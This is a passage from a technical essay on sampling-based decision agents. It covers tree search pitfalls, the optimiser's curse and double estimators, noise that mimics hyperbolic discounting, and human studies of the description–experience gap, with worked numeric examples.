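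That precaution resembles avoiding temptation. Evans and colleagues model people who discount a reward at delay d by the factor 1/(1 + kd), where k measures their impatience. Someone with this hyperbolic discounting may plan to wait for a better reward and then give in when a lesser one is close. In their example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and stops there. She is naive, since she expects her later self to value the options as she does now. Beth, whom Evans and colleagues call sophisticated, has similar preferences but takes a longer route because she predicts that she would give in.

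To predict its later choices exactly, a sampling agent has to simulate its later self drawing samples, which requires simulating the selves after that. With two options and ten samples of each, one choice needs 20 simulations, and a plan with five choices needs 20^5, or 3.2 million. In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), Kocsis and Szepesvári describe an earlier planning method that builds a similar tree of simulations, with a fixed number of branches at every step. They point out that finding a single near-optimal action this way can take an overwhelming amount of computation.

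### Tree search

Kocsis and Szepesvári's alternative, UCT, saves work by simulating promising branches more often. It is the most widely used form of Monte Carlo tree search, a family of methods that build up a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe each round as follows:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the present situation, follow the tree downwards, choosing an action at each point by the rule below.
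2. **Evaluation.** On reaching a situation that is not yet in the tree, add it and estimate its value, for example by playing random moves to the end of the game.
3. **Updating.** Include the result in the average of every situation along the path.

When time runs out, the agent takes the first action with the highest average. The selection rule treats each choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. It picks the action with the highest value of

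average result + c × √(ln N / n_a),

where N is the number of simulations that have passed through this situation, n_a is the number that continued with action a, and c sets how much the search explores. In two-player games, the rule picks the opponent's moves by how well they turn out for the opponent.

Suppose action A has averaged 0.6 over 80 simulations and action B has averaged 0.5 over 20. With c = 1, A scores 0.84 and B scores 0.98, so the next simulation goes to B. With c = 0.4, both score about 0.69, with A slightly ahead. An action that keeps doing badly gets fewer and fewer simulations but never drops out entirely.

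The tree also determines what the agent assumes about its later choices. At first the agent simulates these choices almost at random, but as results accumulate it simulates the better ones more often. The average for a situation therefore starts near the value of choosing at random and approaches the value of choosing well. Kocsis and Szepesvári prove that the probability of picking a wrong first action approaches zero as the number of simulations grows.

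They also tested UCT on artificial 20-turn games with two possible moves per turn. Plain Monte Carlo planning, which tries all moves equally often, levelled off at a significant error rate because it rates a move by the average reply rather than the best one. UCT converged on the correct move, and the number of simulations it needed grew roughly with the square root of the number of possible games, about as fast as for alpha-beta, a standard exact search method. In the worst case, however, convergence can take longer than exponential time in the depth of the tree, according to a proof by Coquelin and Munos that Nguyen and Ramanujan cite.

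### Missing a refutation

Tree search can overlook a narrow line of play that refutes a promising move. Suppose a chess move loses by force, but only if the opponent plays three specific replies, each one of 30 legal moves. Random play produces all three about once in 27,000 simulations. If the agent wins 60% of the other simulations, it will rate this move above a safe one that wins 55%. UCT directs more simulations to the refutation once its first moves start to look good for the opponent, but those moves look ordinary until the search has found the whole line.

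The mirror bet is similarly dangerous because most small sets of samples miss the disaster. But that disaster really is improbable, whereas a competent opponent will play the refutation every time.

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, call such positions shallow traps. They took positions from 200 grandmaster chess games, and about 12% of the positions taken 47 half-moves into a game contained one. They then let UCT examine as many positions as an exhaustive search needs to find the trap. On a scale where −1 is a certain loss, UCT rated a move that lost immediately at −0.250, against −0.092 for the best move. It rated a move that allowed the opponent a forced win in five moves at −0.066, against −0.063 for the best move. These figures come from single boards, but a further test suggests that more search wouldn't have solved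 the problem. When UCT started inside the deeper traps and examined ten times as many positions, its estimate stayed above −0.15. In the five-move trap, it spent nearly 70% of its time looking beyond the depth of the forced win.

Searching more can even make choices worse. Nguyen and Ramanujan built artificial games in which a wrong move can turn a won position into a lost one, and found that UCT chose worse with a larger search under a wide range of conditions. In the hardest of these games, the share of winning positions many moves ahead is nearly the same after a right move as after a wrong one, so averaging over distant positions hides the difference. Their proof covers only extreme settings. With a budget of 1,000 positions, it requires a c of about 8,500, while Ramanujan and colleagues used 0.4. However, positions with few safe moves are common in real chess. In 40–50% of the chess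 positions Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed which side was winning, according to the chess program Stockfish.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, reports that tree search works well for Go, where moves have hidden long-term effects, while exhaustive search with a good evaluation function does better in chess, where one capture can completely change the position. But AlphaZero, which guides its tree search with a trained neural network instead of random play, beat the chess engine Stockfish in 2017. How often an agent falls into traps therefore depends heavily on which continuations it simulates and how well it evaluates them.

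### Taking the best of several noisy estimates

Some planners avoid averaging over bad later choices by giving each situation the highest estimated value among its options. Because of the optimiser's curse, this tends to overestimate the value of later situations, which can change the agent's earlier choices.

Suppose the agent can take a sure 1 or enter a state with ten options. Each option is truly worth 0, and the agent's independent, normally distributed estimates of them have a standard error of 1. The highest of the ten averages 1.54, so the agent values the state at 1.54 on average. It enters whenever at least one estimate exceeds 1, which happens with probability

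1 − Φ(1)^10 = 1 − 0.841^10 = 82%.

When the agent enters, it gives up 1 for something worth 0, so it loses 0.82 per decision on average. With four times as many samples, the standard error falls to 0.5 and the agent enters 21% of the time.

Longer plans make the error larger. If each of the ten options leads to ten more, and the agent estimates only the final outcomes, all worth 0, the state's estimated value is the highest of 100 estimates and averages 2.51. With a third round of choices, it averages 3.24. The error grows faster if every step brings a reward. An agent that makes ten choices in a row, each among ten rewards worth 0 and estimated with new errors, overestimates the plan by 1.54 per step on average, or 15.4 in total.

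Van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), shows how large overestimation can become in Q-learning, a method that learns the long-run value of each action from experience. His learner could place any of 170 one-dollar bets at roulette, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or stop playing, which pays $0. It updated each bet's value using the bet's payoff plus 95% of the highest estimated value on the next spin, so one overestimate raised others. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, it valued every bet at more than $22. Decreasing the learning rate more slowly reduced this to between $9 and $10, still far too high for a losing bet.

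### Selecting with one set of samples and evaluating with another

Van Hasselt's double estimator applies the fresh-sample correction for the optimiser's curse to states inside a plan. The agent randomly splits each option's samples into sets A and B, finds the option with the highest average in A, and values the state at that option's average in B. In a one-step choice, this split corrects only the payoff the agent expects, but in a plan it also affects whether the agent enters the state.

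In the example with ten worthless options, the double estimator values the state at 0 on average. Each half has a standard error of 1.41, so the agent still enters 24% of the time, compared with 82% before. The agent can lower the standard deviation to about 1.12 by swapping the roles of A and B and averaging the two results, as *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) describes. In the roulette experiment, the learner that used two sets of estimates approached the correct values much more quickly.

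When the options differ in value, the double estimator is too low on average, because the option with the highest average in set A is sometimes an inferior one. Suppose the two options from the earlier example, each with a standard deviation of 10 and sampled 100 times, are worth 1 and 0. The higher of the two averages overestimates the better option's value by 0.20 on average. If the samples are split in half, the better option has the higher average in set A 69% of the time, so the double estimator averages 0.69, which is 0.31 too low. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that the double estimator's bias can be larger than the bias it removes, and cites proofs that no estimator is unbiased for all normal distributions.

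The estimate of 0.69 is too low as an estimate of the best option's value, but it is exactly what an agent that chooses with 50 samples will get on average. The double estimator therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the state's value to an agent that will later choose with as many samples as set A contains.

Financial analysts face the same problem with options that the holder can exercise early, because the value depends on later decisions to exercise or wait. *A Stochastic Mesh Method for Pricing High-Dimensional American Options* describes a method that Broadie and Glasserman published in 1997. The method computes two estimates of the price, one too high on average and the other too low, which together give a confidence interval for the true price.

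The remedy depends on the two sets having different errors. Double DQN, a widely used version for neural networks, trains only one network and uses an older copy of it as the second estimator, as *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) explains. The copy probably shares some of the network's errors, which the double estimator cannot remove.

### Noise that looks like impatience

Simulations of the distant future are usually less accurate than simulations of tomorrow. The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson show in *Myopia and Discounting* (2017) that this alone can make a perfectly patient agent seem impatient. Their agent simulates the utility u of a future event without bias, but with an error variance that grows in proportion to the delay t. It then combines the simulation with a prior, much as in Smith and Winkler's correction. On average, its estimate is

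m + D(t) × (u − m), with D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt),

where m is the prior mean and α is the error variance per unit of delay divided by the variance of the prior. If m is 0, the agent multiplies future utilities on average by the same hyperbolic factor that Evans and colleagues use for genuine impatience.

Suppose the agent can have 10 now or 15 in ten days. The prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and each day of delay adds 10 to the error variance, so α is 0.1. At ten days D is 0.5, and the agent values the later reward at 7.5 on average. It takes the 10 now 69% of the time, although it cares equally about both dates. With the same noise but no prior, it would value the later reward at 15 on average and wait 69% of the time.

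If both rewards are delayed by another 100 days, the agent values the smaller at 0.91 on average and the larger at 1.25, so its average preference reverses, as a hyperbolic discounter's would. But the noise is now so large relative to the difference that the agent picks the larger reward only 53% of the time. Averaging four times as many simulations cuts α to 0.025. In the original choice between 10 now and 15 in ten days, the agent then values the later reward at 12 on average and waits 69% of the time instead of 31%.

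The formula shrinks future utilities towards the prior mean, which need not be zero. If the prior mean is 5, the agent would on average value a reward of 2 that arrives in ten days at 3.5. If the prior mean is 0, the agent underestimates future losses as much as future gains, so it may put off an unpleasant task even if the task gets worse with delay.

### Telling the distortions apart

An analyst can look for each distortion in a record of behaviour, but most of the distortions resemble some ordinary preference. Telling the two apart usually requires choices made under different conditions.

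**Overestimating later options.** The agent gives up sure gains to reach situations with many options, and then gets less than it gave up. In the example with a sure 1, the agent gives it up 16% of the time to enter a state with one worthless option, 29% of the time if there are two and 82% if there are ten. Someone who enjoys having a choice might behave the same way, but more time to think would not change that taste, whereas it would make a sampling agent enter less often.

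A sampling agent can misjudge its own later choices, so it may put effort into gaining an opportunity and then not use it, as when it travels to the ticket shop and buys nothing. Temptation can also make people abandon their plans, but its effect depends on how soon the rewards arrive. A sampling agent abandons its plan just as often if every reward is a month away, provided it simulates distant outcomes as accurately as near ones.

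**Noise from later steps.** The agent's choice about a present bet becomes more random when later events carry large stakes, even if the bet doesn't affect those events. If the agent chooses much more consistently when offered the same bet alone, indifference is unlikely to explain the randomness.

An agent that misses refutations tends to make its serious mistakes in positions where one precise sequence defeats an attractive move. It still avoids dangers that are easy to see, such as a loss one move away, whereas an agent that liked risk would accept those too.

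**Apparent impatience.** The agent becomes more patient when it has more time to think or more experience with that kind of reward. Its choices between two distant rewards are close to random, whereas a real discounter with little noise chooses consistently. Gabaix and Laibson also predict that their agent won't pay to restrict its later choices, because it will forecast the event better when it is closer. A sophisticated discounter like Beth may pay. Willingness to pay may not distinguish the two if the agent's later self forecasts no better, as with the agent that pays to avoid the mirror-bet shop.

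## Checking the model against human choices

An agent that draws a few representative samples usually overlooks rare outcomes, while one whose samples favour extreme outcomes can give rare ones too much weight. People tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when they read the odds and too little when they learn from experience, a difference psychologists call the description–experience gap. In a choice from description, people read what can happen and how likely it is, as parents do when they look up a vaccine's side effects. In a choice from experience, they learn from the outcomes they encounter, as a doctor does over years of vaccinating children.

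### Measuring the gap

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared the two kinds of choice in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). They recruited 100 students at the Technion in Haifa and gave each three of the six problems below. Half the students read the odds. The others saw two buttons, one for each option, and clicking a button drew a random outcome from its option. They could click as often as they liked before making one choice for real money. The typical student made about 15 draws per problem, roughly seven from each option.

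The table shows how often each group chose the option with the higher expected value. The last column shows how often a sampling agent would choose it with seven representative samples of each option, if utility equals money and the agent breaks ties at random.

| Problem | Higher expected value | Alternative | Description | Experience | Sampling agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% chance of 4 | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% | 58% |
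| 2 | 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% | 53% |
| 3 | Certain loss of 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% | 52% |
| 4 | Certain loss of 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% | 58% |
| 5 | 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% | 52% |
| 6 | 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% | 22% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. In every problem, the students who learned from experience chose as if they gave the rare outcome less weight. Each percentage comes from only 25 students, so any one percentage could easily be off by ten points.

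The sampling agent comes close to the experience group in problems 4 and 6, but in problems 1, 3 and 5 it neglects the rare outcome much less than the students did. The students' draws explain part of this difference. In problem 5, 18 of the 25 students never drew the prize of 32, although someone who makes exactly seven draws misses it only 48% of the time. An agent that averaged each student's own draws would have taken the gamble for the seven who saw the prize, provided they drew it at least once in every ten attempts. It would then have gambled for 28% of the students, not far from the 20% who did gamble. Across all the problems, students chose an option with an attractive rare outcome 58% of the time if they had seen that outcome at least as often as its probability implied, and 23% of the time if they had seen it less often.

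Later studies found a smaller gap. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018). When they counted how often people chose as if they underweighted the rarest outcome, choices from experience and description differed by 9.7 percentage points on average. When they counted how often people chose as cumulative prospect theory predicts, the difference was 13.4 points.

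The size of the gap depends mainly on whether one of the options is certain. It was about 20 points when one was, but on the first measure it nearly disappeared when both were risky. A later review, *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, reports gaps of 18.7 points when one option is certain and 7 points when both are risky. The gaps were similar, at 22.7 and 7.9 points, in experiments where every draw earns or loses money. *Multi-publication data set on experienced-based and description-based risky choice* (2018) contains the data from the 28 publications in the meta-analysis and can be downloaded to test models on such choices.

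### How much small samples explain

Most people in these experiments draw too few samples to learn the odds. In the data that Wulff and colleagues collected, the median number of draws was 20 across both options, and 14 when one option was certain. In 36% of trials, people never saw one or more of the possible outcomes. They drew slightly more when losses were possible and slightly less in later problems. In one experiment, a tenfold increase in the stakes raised the typical number of draws from 11 to 33, which fits Vul and colleagues' prediction that people sample more when more is at stake.

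However, a person who makes few draws on a screen may still simulate many outcomes mentally. Even a perfect maximiser would probably neglect a rare prize after seven draws that didn't include it. To learn how people think, researchers have to account for the outcomes each person saw.

Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that sampling error explains the gap, according to Barron and Ursino (2013) in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. If so, the gap should vanish when the outcomes people see match the odds that others read. Researchers have tried several ways to arrange this:

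| Method | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Describing one person's draws to another person | 4.8 and 10 in two studies |
| Requiring a large number of draws, such as 100 | 15 to 20 in three experiments |
| Also drawing without replacement, so that frequencies match the odds | 18.7 and 22.7 in two experiments |

Across these and similar methods, the average remaining gap was 14.8 points. But the methods can affect choices. For example, if one person draws only zeros from a gamble, another reads that it pays 0 for certain. If the alternative is 3 for certain, both will make the same choice whatever they think about rare events. Requiring 100 draws prevents people from stopping when they feel they have seen enough.

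Wulff and colleagues avoided these methods by selecting 3,681 trials in which people happened to see outcomes at close to their true frequencies. A gap remained in five of the six problems with enough such trials. Small samples therefore explain a substantial part, but not all, of the original gap. The share is uncertain because the remaining gap ranges from 3.5 to 26.1 points across studies.

Another check is whether people choose the option whose draws had the higher average, as an agent that averaged all its draws would always do if utility equals money. People did so 89% of the time when they had missed an outcome, but only 66% of the time when they had seen them all. The 89% is weaker evidence for averaging than it seems, because missing an outcome often makes the choice look easy. The 66% is low enough that other factors could also affect choices, such as diminishing utility or remembering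 only some of the draws. People might also give recent draws more weight, but only ten of 21 studies found this effect. Nine found no effect of order, and two found that earlier draws mattered more.

### When rare outcomes are also extreme

Small samples cannot explain why experience also changes choices when a gamble's outcomes are equally likely. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, Ludvig and Spetch (2011) gave people risky options with two equally likely outcomes. Compared with people who read the odds, those who learned from experience took more risks for gains than for losses. An agent with representative samples would be just as likely to overestimate such a gamble as to underestimate it, so it would choose at random between the gamble and a sure outcome equal to its average.

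One explanation is that people remember the best and worst outcomes most easily. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) tested how this tendency combines with the neglect of rare outcomes. They had 250 students choose repeatedly between pictures of doors that won or lost points, and analysed data from 241 of them. After each choice, the students saw the outcomes of both doors. For every student, the most extreme outcomes were +40 and −40. In one group these were also the rare outcomes, each with a 10% chance. In the other group they came up 90% of the time, and the rare outcome was 0.

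Students chose between a risky door and a door that always gave the risky door's average outcome. Mason and colleagues analysed the last three of six blocks, which began after each student had made 144 such choices. Most students would have seen each rare outcome several times by then, so not having seen the rare outcomes can hardly explain their choices. If small samples are responsible, the students must have been drawing them from memory.

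Mason and colleagues simulated an agent that recalls one to five randomly chosen past outcomes of each door and picks the door with the higher average. They report that recalling three outcomes fitted best. They then raised the probability of recalling an extreme outcome by 5%. The table compares the students' choices with the rates the model predicts, assuming that 5% means five percentage points for each outcome recalled.

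| Risky door | Students who chose it | Three samples | Three samples, extremes boosted | Two samples, extremes boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of +40, otherwise 0 | 24% | 27% | 39% | 28% |
| 10% chance of −40, otherwise 0 | 79% | 73% | 61% | 72% |
| 90% chance of +40, otherwise 0 | 91% | 73% | 86% | 90% |
| 90% chance of −40, otherwise 0 | 7% | 27% | 14% | 10% |

The boost was necessary because the simple model predicts the same behavior for both groups. In that model, an agent chooses the door with a rare gain of 40 exactly as often as the door with a rare escape from losing 40, but the students chose the first 24% of the time and the second only 7%. Boosting extremes makes the agent recall the rare gain more often for the first door and the common loss more often for the second, so it chooses the first door more often than the second, as the students did.

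The exact sample count is less certain. In these calculations, two samples with a boost match all four rates more closely than three do, though the original simulation may have included details that change the rates. Mason and colleagues also chose the size of the boost by hand instead of deriving it from a theory.

Utility-weighted sampling would explain why extremes come to mind more easily, but its basic version gives extremity too much influence. An agent using it is indifferent between a two-outcome gamble and getting the gamble's average for certain, so it would choose each of these four doors half the time. The students were far from indifferent, so rarity affected them much more than extremity did. A version in which the agent forgets rare outcomes might fit better.

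### Tests in memory and frequency judgement

If people recall outcomes in proportion to both frequency and extremity, they should also overestimate how often extreme events happen. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of 39 events in 2015, then had them rate how extreme each event was. They excluded 22 people who failed attention checks. The more extreme an event seemed, the more people overestimated its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across events and 0.14 across individual judgements. Participants overestimated the frequency of murder by a factor of about 159 but slightly underestimated that of headaches.

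This result fits utility-weighted sampling, but a simpler explanation could also account for it. The extreme events were also rarer, and people tend to overestimate how often rare events happen, whether or not they are extreme. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge this problem and turn to two experiments published by Madan and others in 2014, in which the extreme and ordinary outcomes were equally common.

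In the first of these experiments, people learned by trial and error that one door gave 40 points or nothing, with equal probability, and that another took away 40 points or nothing. They then reported which outcome of each door came to mind first and estimated how often each had occurred. Most people thought of the outcome of 40 first and overestimated its frequency. Those who first recalled the large gain took more risks with gains, while those who first recalled the large loss took fewer risks with losses. This is the best evidence for value-driven sampling in people, because rarity can't explain it. But it doesn't prove that memory caused the choices, since people who care more about large gains and losses might remember them better and respond to them more strongly.

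The model exaggerates these effects. Lieder and colleagues fitted it to the choices in both experiments and estimated four samples per decision. With that number of samples, the model predicted that people would put the frequency of the extreme outcome at 83% to 90%, although the outcome occurred half the time. People's actual estimates were less distorted. A later version, in which the agent learns and forgets gradually, matched people more closely.

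The model also reproduces some classic paradoxes of choice, though not always strongly. In the Allais paradox, most people prefer 2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Removing the 66% chance of 2,400 that both options share leaves a choice between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500, and most people then prefer the chance of 2,500. Someone who maximises expected utility would not switch, because removing the same thing from both options cannot change which is better.

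Utility-weighted sampling explains the switch by which outcomes the agent simulates most. In the first choice, the agent devotes 42% of its simulations to the 1% chance of ending up with nothing. With settings that Lieder and colleagues had estimated from other choices, it takes the certain 2,400 about 56% of the time. In the second choice, it takes the chance of 2,500 50.4% of the time, so the predicted preference barely reverses. Lieder and colleagues attribute the weak effect to their estimate that the agent draws ten samples, since fewer samples would increase the bias.

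### Asking people to type what they imagine

Choices and frequency estimates reveal mental samples only indirectly. Spicer and colleagues (2026) asked people to produce the samples themselves. In two experiments, with 52 and 51 participants, they showed people eight pairs of gambles with the odds stated. Participants imagined drawing balls marked with amounts of money from two jars and typed the outcomes one after another, alternating between the gambles. After two minutes they chose the gamble they would rather play, knowing that one of their choices would determine a bonus.

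Spicer and colleagues excluded one participant from the first experiment and five from the second for mostly typing only the best outcome of the riskier gamble. The remaining participants typed about 27 outcomes per gamble in the first experiment and 24 in the second. The analysis of which outcomes they typed covers only the riskier gamble in each pair, because most of the safer gambles had only one possible outcome.

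Participants typed likely outcomes more often than unlikely ones, but not in full proportion to their probability. For each additional percentage point of stated probability, an outcome's share of the responses rose by 0.80 percentage points in the first experiment and 0.70 in the second. Representative sampling would give an increase of 1 point, so people produced rare outcomes too often and common ones too rarely.

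DFTe, a variant of decision field theory, would give a slope of 0.80 if people were distracted 20% of the time and 0.70 if they were distracted 30% of the time. An agent with ten samples would buy the ticket 68% of the time at the lower distraction rate and 82% at the higher one, compared with 9.6% under representative sampling.

The first outcome that participants typed showed no clear bias. The slopes were 1.10 in the first experiment and 0.93 in the second, and neither differed reliably from 1. However, the 95% confidence interval in the second experiment runs from 0.72 to 1.13, so the data don't rule out a moderate bias from the start. If people make quick decisions after one or two mental samples, they may neglect rare outcomes even though they would overproduce them in a longer sequence.

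After accounting for probability, Spicer and colleagues found that an outcome's value had no detectable effect on how often people typed it. They estimated that an outcome would have to exceed £10,000 for its value to change its share of responses by one percentage point. Participants typed large amounts more often than the odds warranted, but those amounts were also rare, which was enough to explain the excess.

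Participants repeated their previous response less often than they would have if each response were an independent draw with the same overall frequencies. In the first experiment, 57% of responses matched the one before, compared with an expected 63%. In the second, 54% matched, compared with an expected 60%. In the two gambles with more than two outcomes, participants who switched tended to move to a similar amount. Most sampling models, including utility-weighted sampling, assume independent draws, so they predict neither pattern.

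Spicer and colleagues tested twelve rules for predicting choices from the outcomes participants typed. The best rule takes the square root of each amount, keeps the minus sign for losses, and chooses the gamble with the higher average. The square root represents diminishing utility, so this is the sampling agent's rule with a particular utility function. This rule's advantage was clear in the first experiment but small in the second, where a rule that gives every outcome equal weight was about a third as likely to have produced the choices.

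Adding the typed outcomes to a model based only on the stated odds raised its accuracy from 66.9% to 72.1% in the first experiment and from 77.5% to 80.4% in the second. Participants who happened to type more good outcomes for a gamble were more likely to choose it.

Typing may have changed people's preferences instead of revealing them. In the second experiment, participants made choices both before and after typing, and they took more risks afterwards. One choice was between a certain £2 and a gamble that paid £101 with a 1% chance and £1 otherwise. The share who chose the gamble rose from 52% before typing to 70% after. Spicer and colleagues suggest that a long sequence of responses drew attention to the rare prize. In an earlier study that repeated the same choices without the typing task, people did not take more risks the second time, but the participants and procedures differed.

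There are other reasons to doubt that typed responses are a direct record of thought. Two minutes is much longer than the roughly ten seconds people took to make the same choices in the earlier study. Some participants may have tried to make their answers look random, and people who do so often avoid repetition. Others may have tried to convey the whole gamble, which requires including the rare outcome even if it would not normally come to mind. The findings are therefore stronger evidence about which outcomes people can readily produce than about what they consider before an ordinary choice.

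### Why the studies disagree about value

The experience studies suggest that extreme outcomes come to mind more easily even when they are no rarer than others, but in the typing study an outcome's value made no difference to how easily it came to mind. Most people in the door experiments recalled the extreme outcome first, while those in the typing study started with likely ones.

The conflict is large for the gamble with the £101 prize. Compared with the certain £2, it gains £99 with a probability of 0.01 and loses £1 otherwise, so it is equivalent to the ticket with a prize of 100. Utility-weighted sampling in its basic form predicts that people imagine the £101 about half the time, but the regression lines from the typing study imply about 8% in the first experiment and 11% in the second. Spicer and colleagues suggest that their amounts may have been too small to show an effect of value,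 but the basic model predicts a large effect even for this gamble.

Random noise could reconcile the model with the typing study. When Lieder and colleagues simulate how people price gambles, random errors in the utilities also affect which outcomes the agent samples. Noise of the size they estimated would often make the difference between £1 and £2 seem larger than it is, so the agent would imagine the £1 more often. The expected share of £101 would then fall to roughly a tenth, close to what the typing study found. The study is therefore clearer evidence against the basic model than against the noisy version.

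A simpler explanation starts from Lieder and colleagues' claim that extreme outcomes leave strong memories. People who have only read about a gamble lack those memories, so they may rely on the stated probabilities when they imagine its outcomes. This would explain both sets of results, but value-driven sampling would then apply only to choices from experience. Lieder and colleagues also use utility-weighted sampling to explain choices from description, assuming that large differences in payoff attract attention, but the typing study gives that assumption little support.

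The tasks also differ in what people compare. For choices between two described options, utility-weighted sampling favours pairs of outcomes that differ greatly, whereas participants in the typing study produced outcomes for one gamble at a time. Knowing that they would soon have to choose should have encouraged them to compare the gambles, but alternating between gambles may have discouraged them from imagining pairs of outcomes.

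Spicer and colleagues recommend a direct test in which people learn the gambles by experience and then type the outcomes that come to mind. If an outcome's value affects what people type only after they learn by experience, that would support the memory explanation. The gambles should include equally likely outcomes that differ widely in value, because in most of the gambles used so far, the larger amounts were also rarer.

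### Predicting new choices

Predicting unseen choices is harder than matching known effects. Lieder and colleagues tested their model on data from the Technion choice prediction tournament, which Erev and others reported in 2010. They estimated the model's settings from one set of problems, then predicted how often people would take the risky option in 60 new ones. They did this separately for choices from description and choices from experience.

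The table shows each model's root mean squared error, a measure of the typical size of its errors, and the correlation between predicted and actual choice rates.

| Model | Choices from | Typical error, in percentage points | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory with random choice | Description | 11 | 0.92 |
| Haruvy's regression model, the tournament winner | Description | 11 | 0.92 |
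| Utility-weighted sampling | Description | 16 | 0.88 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | Description | 29 | 0.86 |
| Priority heuristic, which compares outcomes and probabilities in a fixed order | Description | 38 | 0.65 |
| Improved instance-based learning | Experience | 8 | 0.89 |
| Explorative sampler with recency | Experience | 8 | 0.89 |
| Utility-weighted learning | Experience | 11 | 0.80 |
| Basic reinforcement learning | Experience | 16 | 0.51 |

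For described gambles, utility-weighted sampling predicts how often people choose each option much better than standard prospect theory does. Much of this advantage probably comes from allowing for randomness in choice. Standard prospect theory identified the more popular option more often, in 93% of cases compared with 87% for the sampling model, and a version of prospect theory that includes random choice clearly outperforms utility-weighted sampling. The sampling model's main weakness is that its predictions are too close to 50%. In problems where people preferred the risky option, they took it 79% of the time, while the model predicted 66%.

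For choices from experience, Lieder and colleagues used the version of their model that learns and forgets. It did much better than basic reinforcement learning and not significantly worse than the explorative sampler, which also relies on a sample of past outcomes. An instance-based learning model published after the tournament was significantly more accurate. The explorative sampler's success supports the idea that people draw on small samples of their experience, but not the idea that they favour extreme outcomes.

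Together, the two versions of Lieder and colleagues' model also predicted the direction of the description–experience gap in 95% of the new problems. This is a harder test than reproducing one well-known bias, because the gap's direction varies between problems. The tournament took place before BEAST was published, so it does not show whether utility weighting predicts better than BEAST's mixture of sampling tools.

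The estimated sample counts vary widely between data sets. Lieder and colleagues obtained ten samples for described gambles in the tournament and nine for those learned from experience. Their estimates for the experiments with doors range from one to four. The lowest came from fitting how choices changed over time, and that fit also had people choosing completely at random 64% of the time. People may sample more in some tasks than in others, but the estimates also depend on how much randomness the model includes from other sources. A count estimated in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how many samples people draw in another.

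## Inferring preferences from a sampling agent's choices

Sample counts vary between tasks, so an analyst usually has to infer both the sample count and the agent's utilities from the same choices. Bayesian inference can estimate both together if the analyst can calculate how likely each choice is for every combination of utilities and sample count.

### The procedure

1. Choose a family of utilities. Each outcome can have its own utility, or a formula with a few parameters can cover them all, such as a power of the amount of money. One quantity has to serve as the unit, such as the ticket's price of 1.
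2. Choose a sampling rule. It specifies how often the agent simulates each outcome, whether it reweights the samples, whether it evaluates all options in the same scenarios and how it breaks ties.
3. Choose a prior for the utilities and another for the sample count n.
4. For each combination of utilities and n, calculate the probability of every observed choice.
5. Combine these probabilities with the priors using Bayes' rule.

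Step 4 would be easy if the analyst could see the samples, because the samples and the utilities together determine the choice. Nobody observes them, so the analyst adds up the probabilities of all the sets of samples that would have led to the observed choice:

P(choice | u, n) = Σ P(samples | u, n), summing over all sets of samples for which that choice has the highest estimate.

An analyst who averages the samples before working out the choice will wrongly predict that the agent always buys the ticket, because the ticket's average estimate is +1. Under representative sampling, the utilities u affect only how the agent judges the outcomes it simulates, but under utility-weighted sampling they also affect which outcomes it simulates.

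The result is a joint posterior over utilities and sample counts:

P(u, n | choices) ∝ P(u) × P(n) × Π P(choice | u, n), multiplying over all observed choices.

Adding up the joint posterior over every n gives the posterior for the utilities alone, which then reflects the analyst's uncertainty about n.

This formula assumes that the agent draws the same number of samples for every decision. If the number changes between decisions, the analyst has to average over n within each choice and then multiply the results across choices. For example, suppose Alice buys the ticket once in ten offers, values the prize at 200, and draws either 1 or 100 samples with equal probability. The likelihood of her record is 0.046 if she picks the number once and keeps it for all ten offers, and 0.098 if she picks it afresh for each offer.

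### One purchase in ten offers

Now suppose the analyst knows neither Alice's sample count nor how much she values the prize. The table shows how well several explanations fit her single purchase. The last column concerns a second bet, which offers the same prize with probability one half at a price of 50.

| Choice model | Value of the prize | Chance of buying the ticket | Likelihood of one purchase in ten | Chance of accepting the second bet |
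|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative sampling, n = 10 | 200 | 9.6% | 0.387 | 95% |
| Representative sampling, n = 10 | 27 | 9.6% | 0.387 | 0% |
| Softmax, any constant | 200 | At least 50% | At most 0.01 | At least 50% |
| Softmax, constant of 3 | 27 | 10.1% | 0.387 | Practically 0% |
| Utility-weighted sampling, n = 10 | 200 | 86% | 0.0000002 | 95% |
| Utility-weighted sampling, n = 10 | 27 | 2.3% | 0.19 | 0% |

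Each likelihood includes a factor of 10 because the purchase could have happened at any of the ten positions in the sequence. For the first row, this gives 10 × 0.0956 × 0.9044^9 = 0.387.

An analyst who assumes softmax choice would conclude that Alice doesn't want the prize much, because a softmax agent that valued it at 200 would buy at least half the time. If the prize is worth 27 to her, buying loses 0.73 on average, and a softmax model with a constant of 3 fits her choices as well as the sampling model does.

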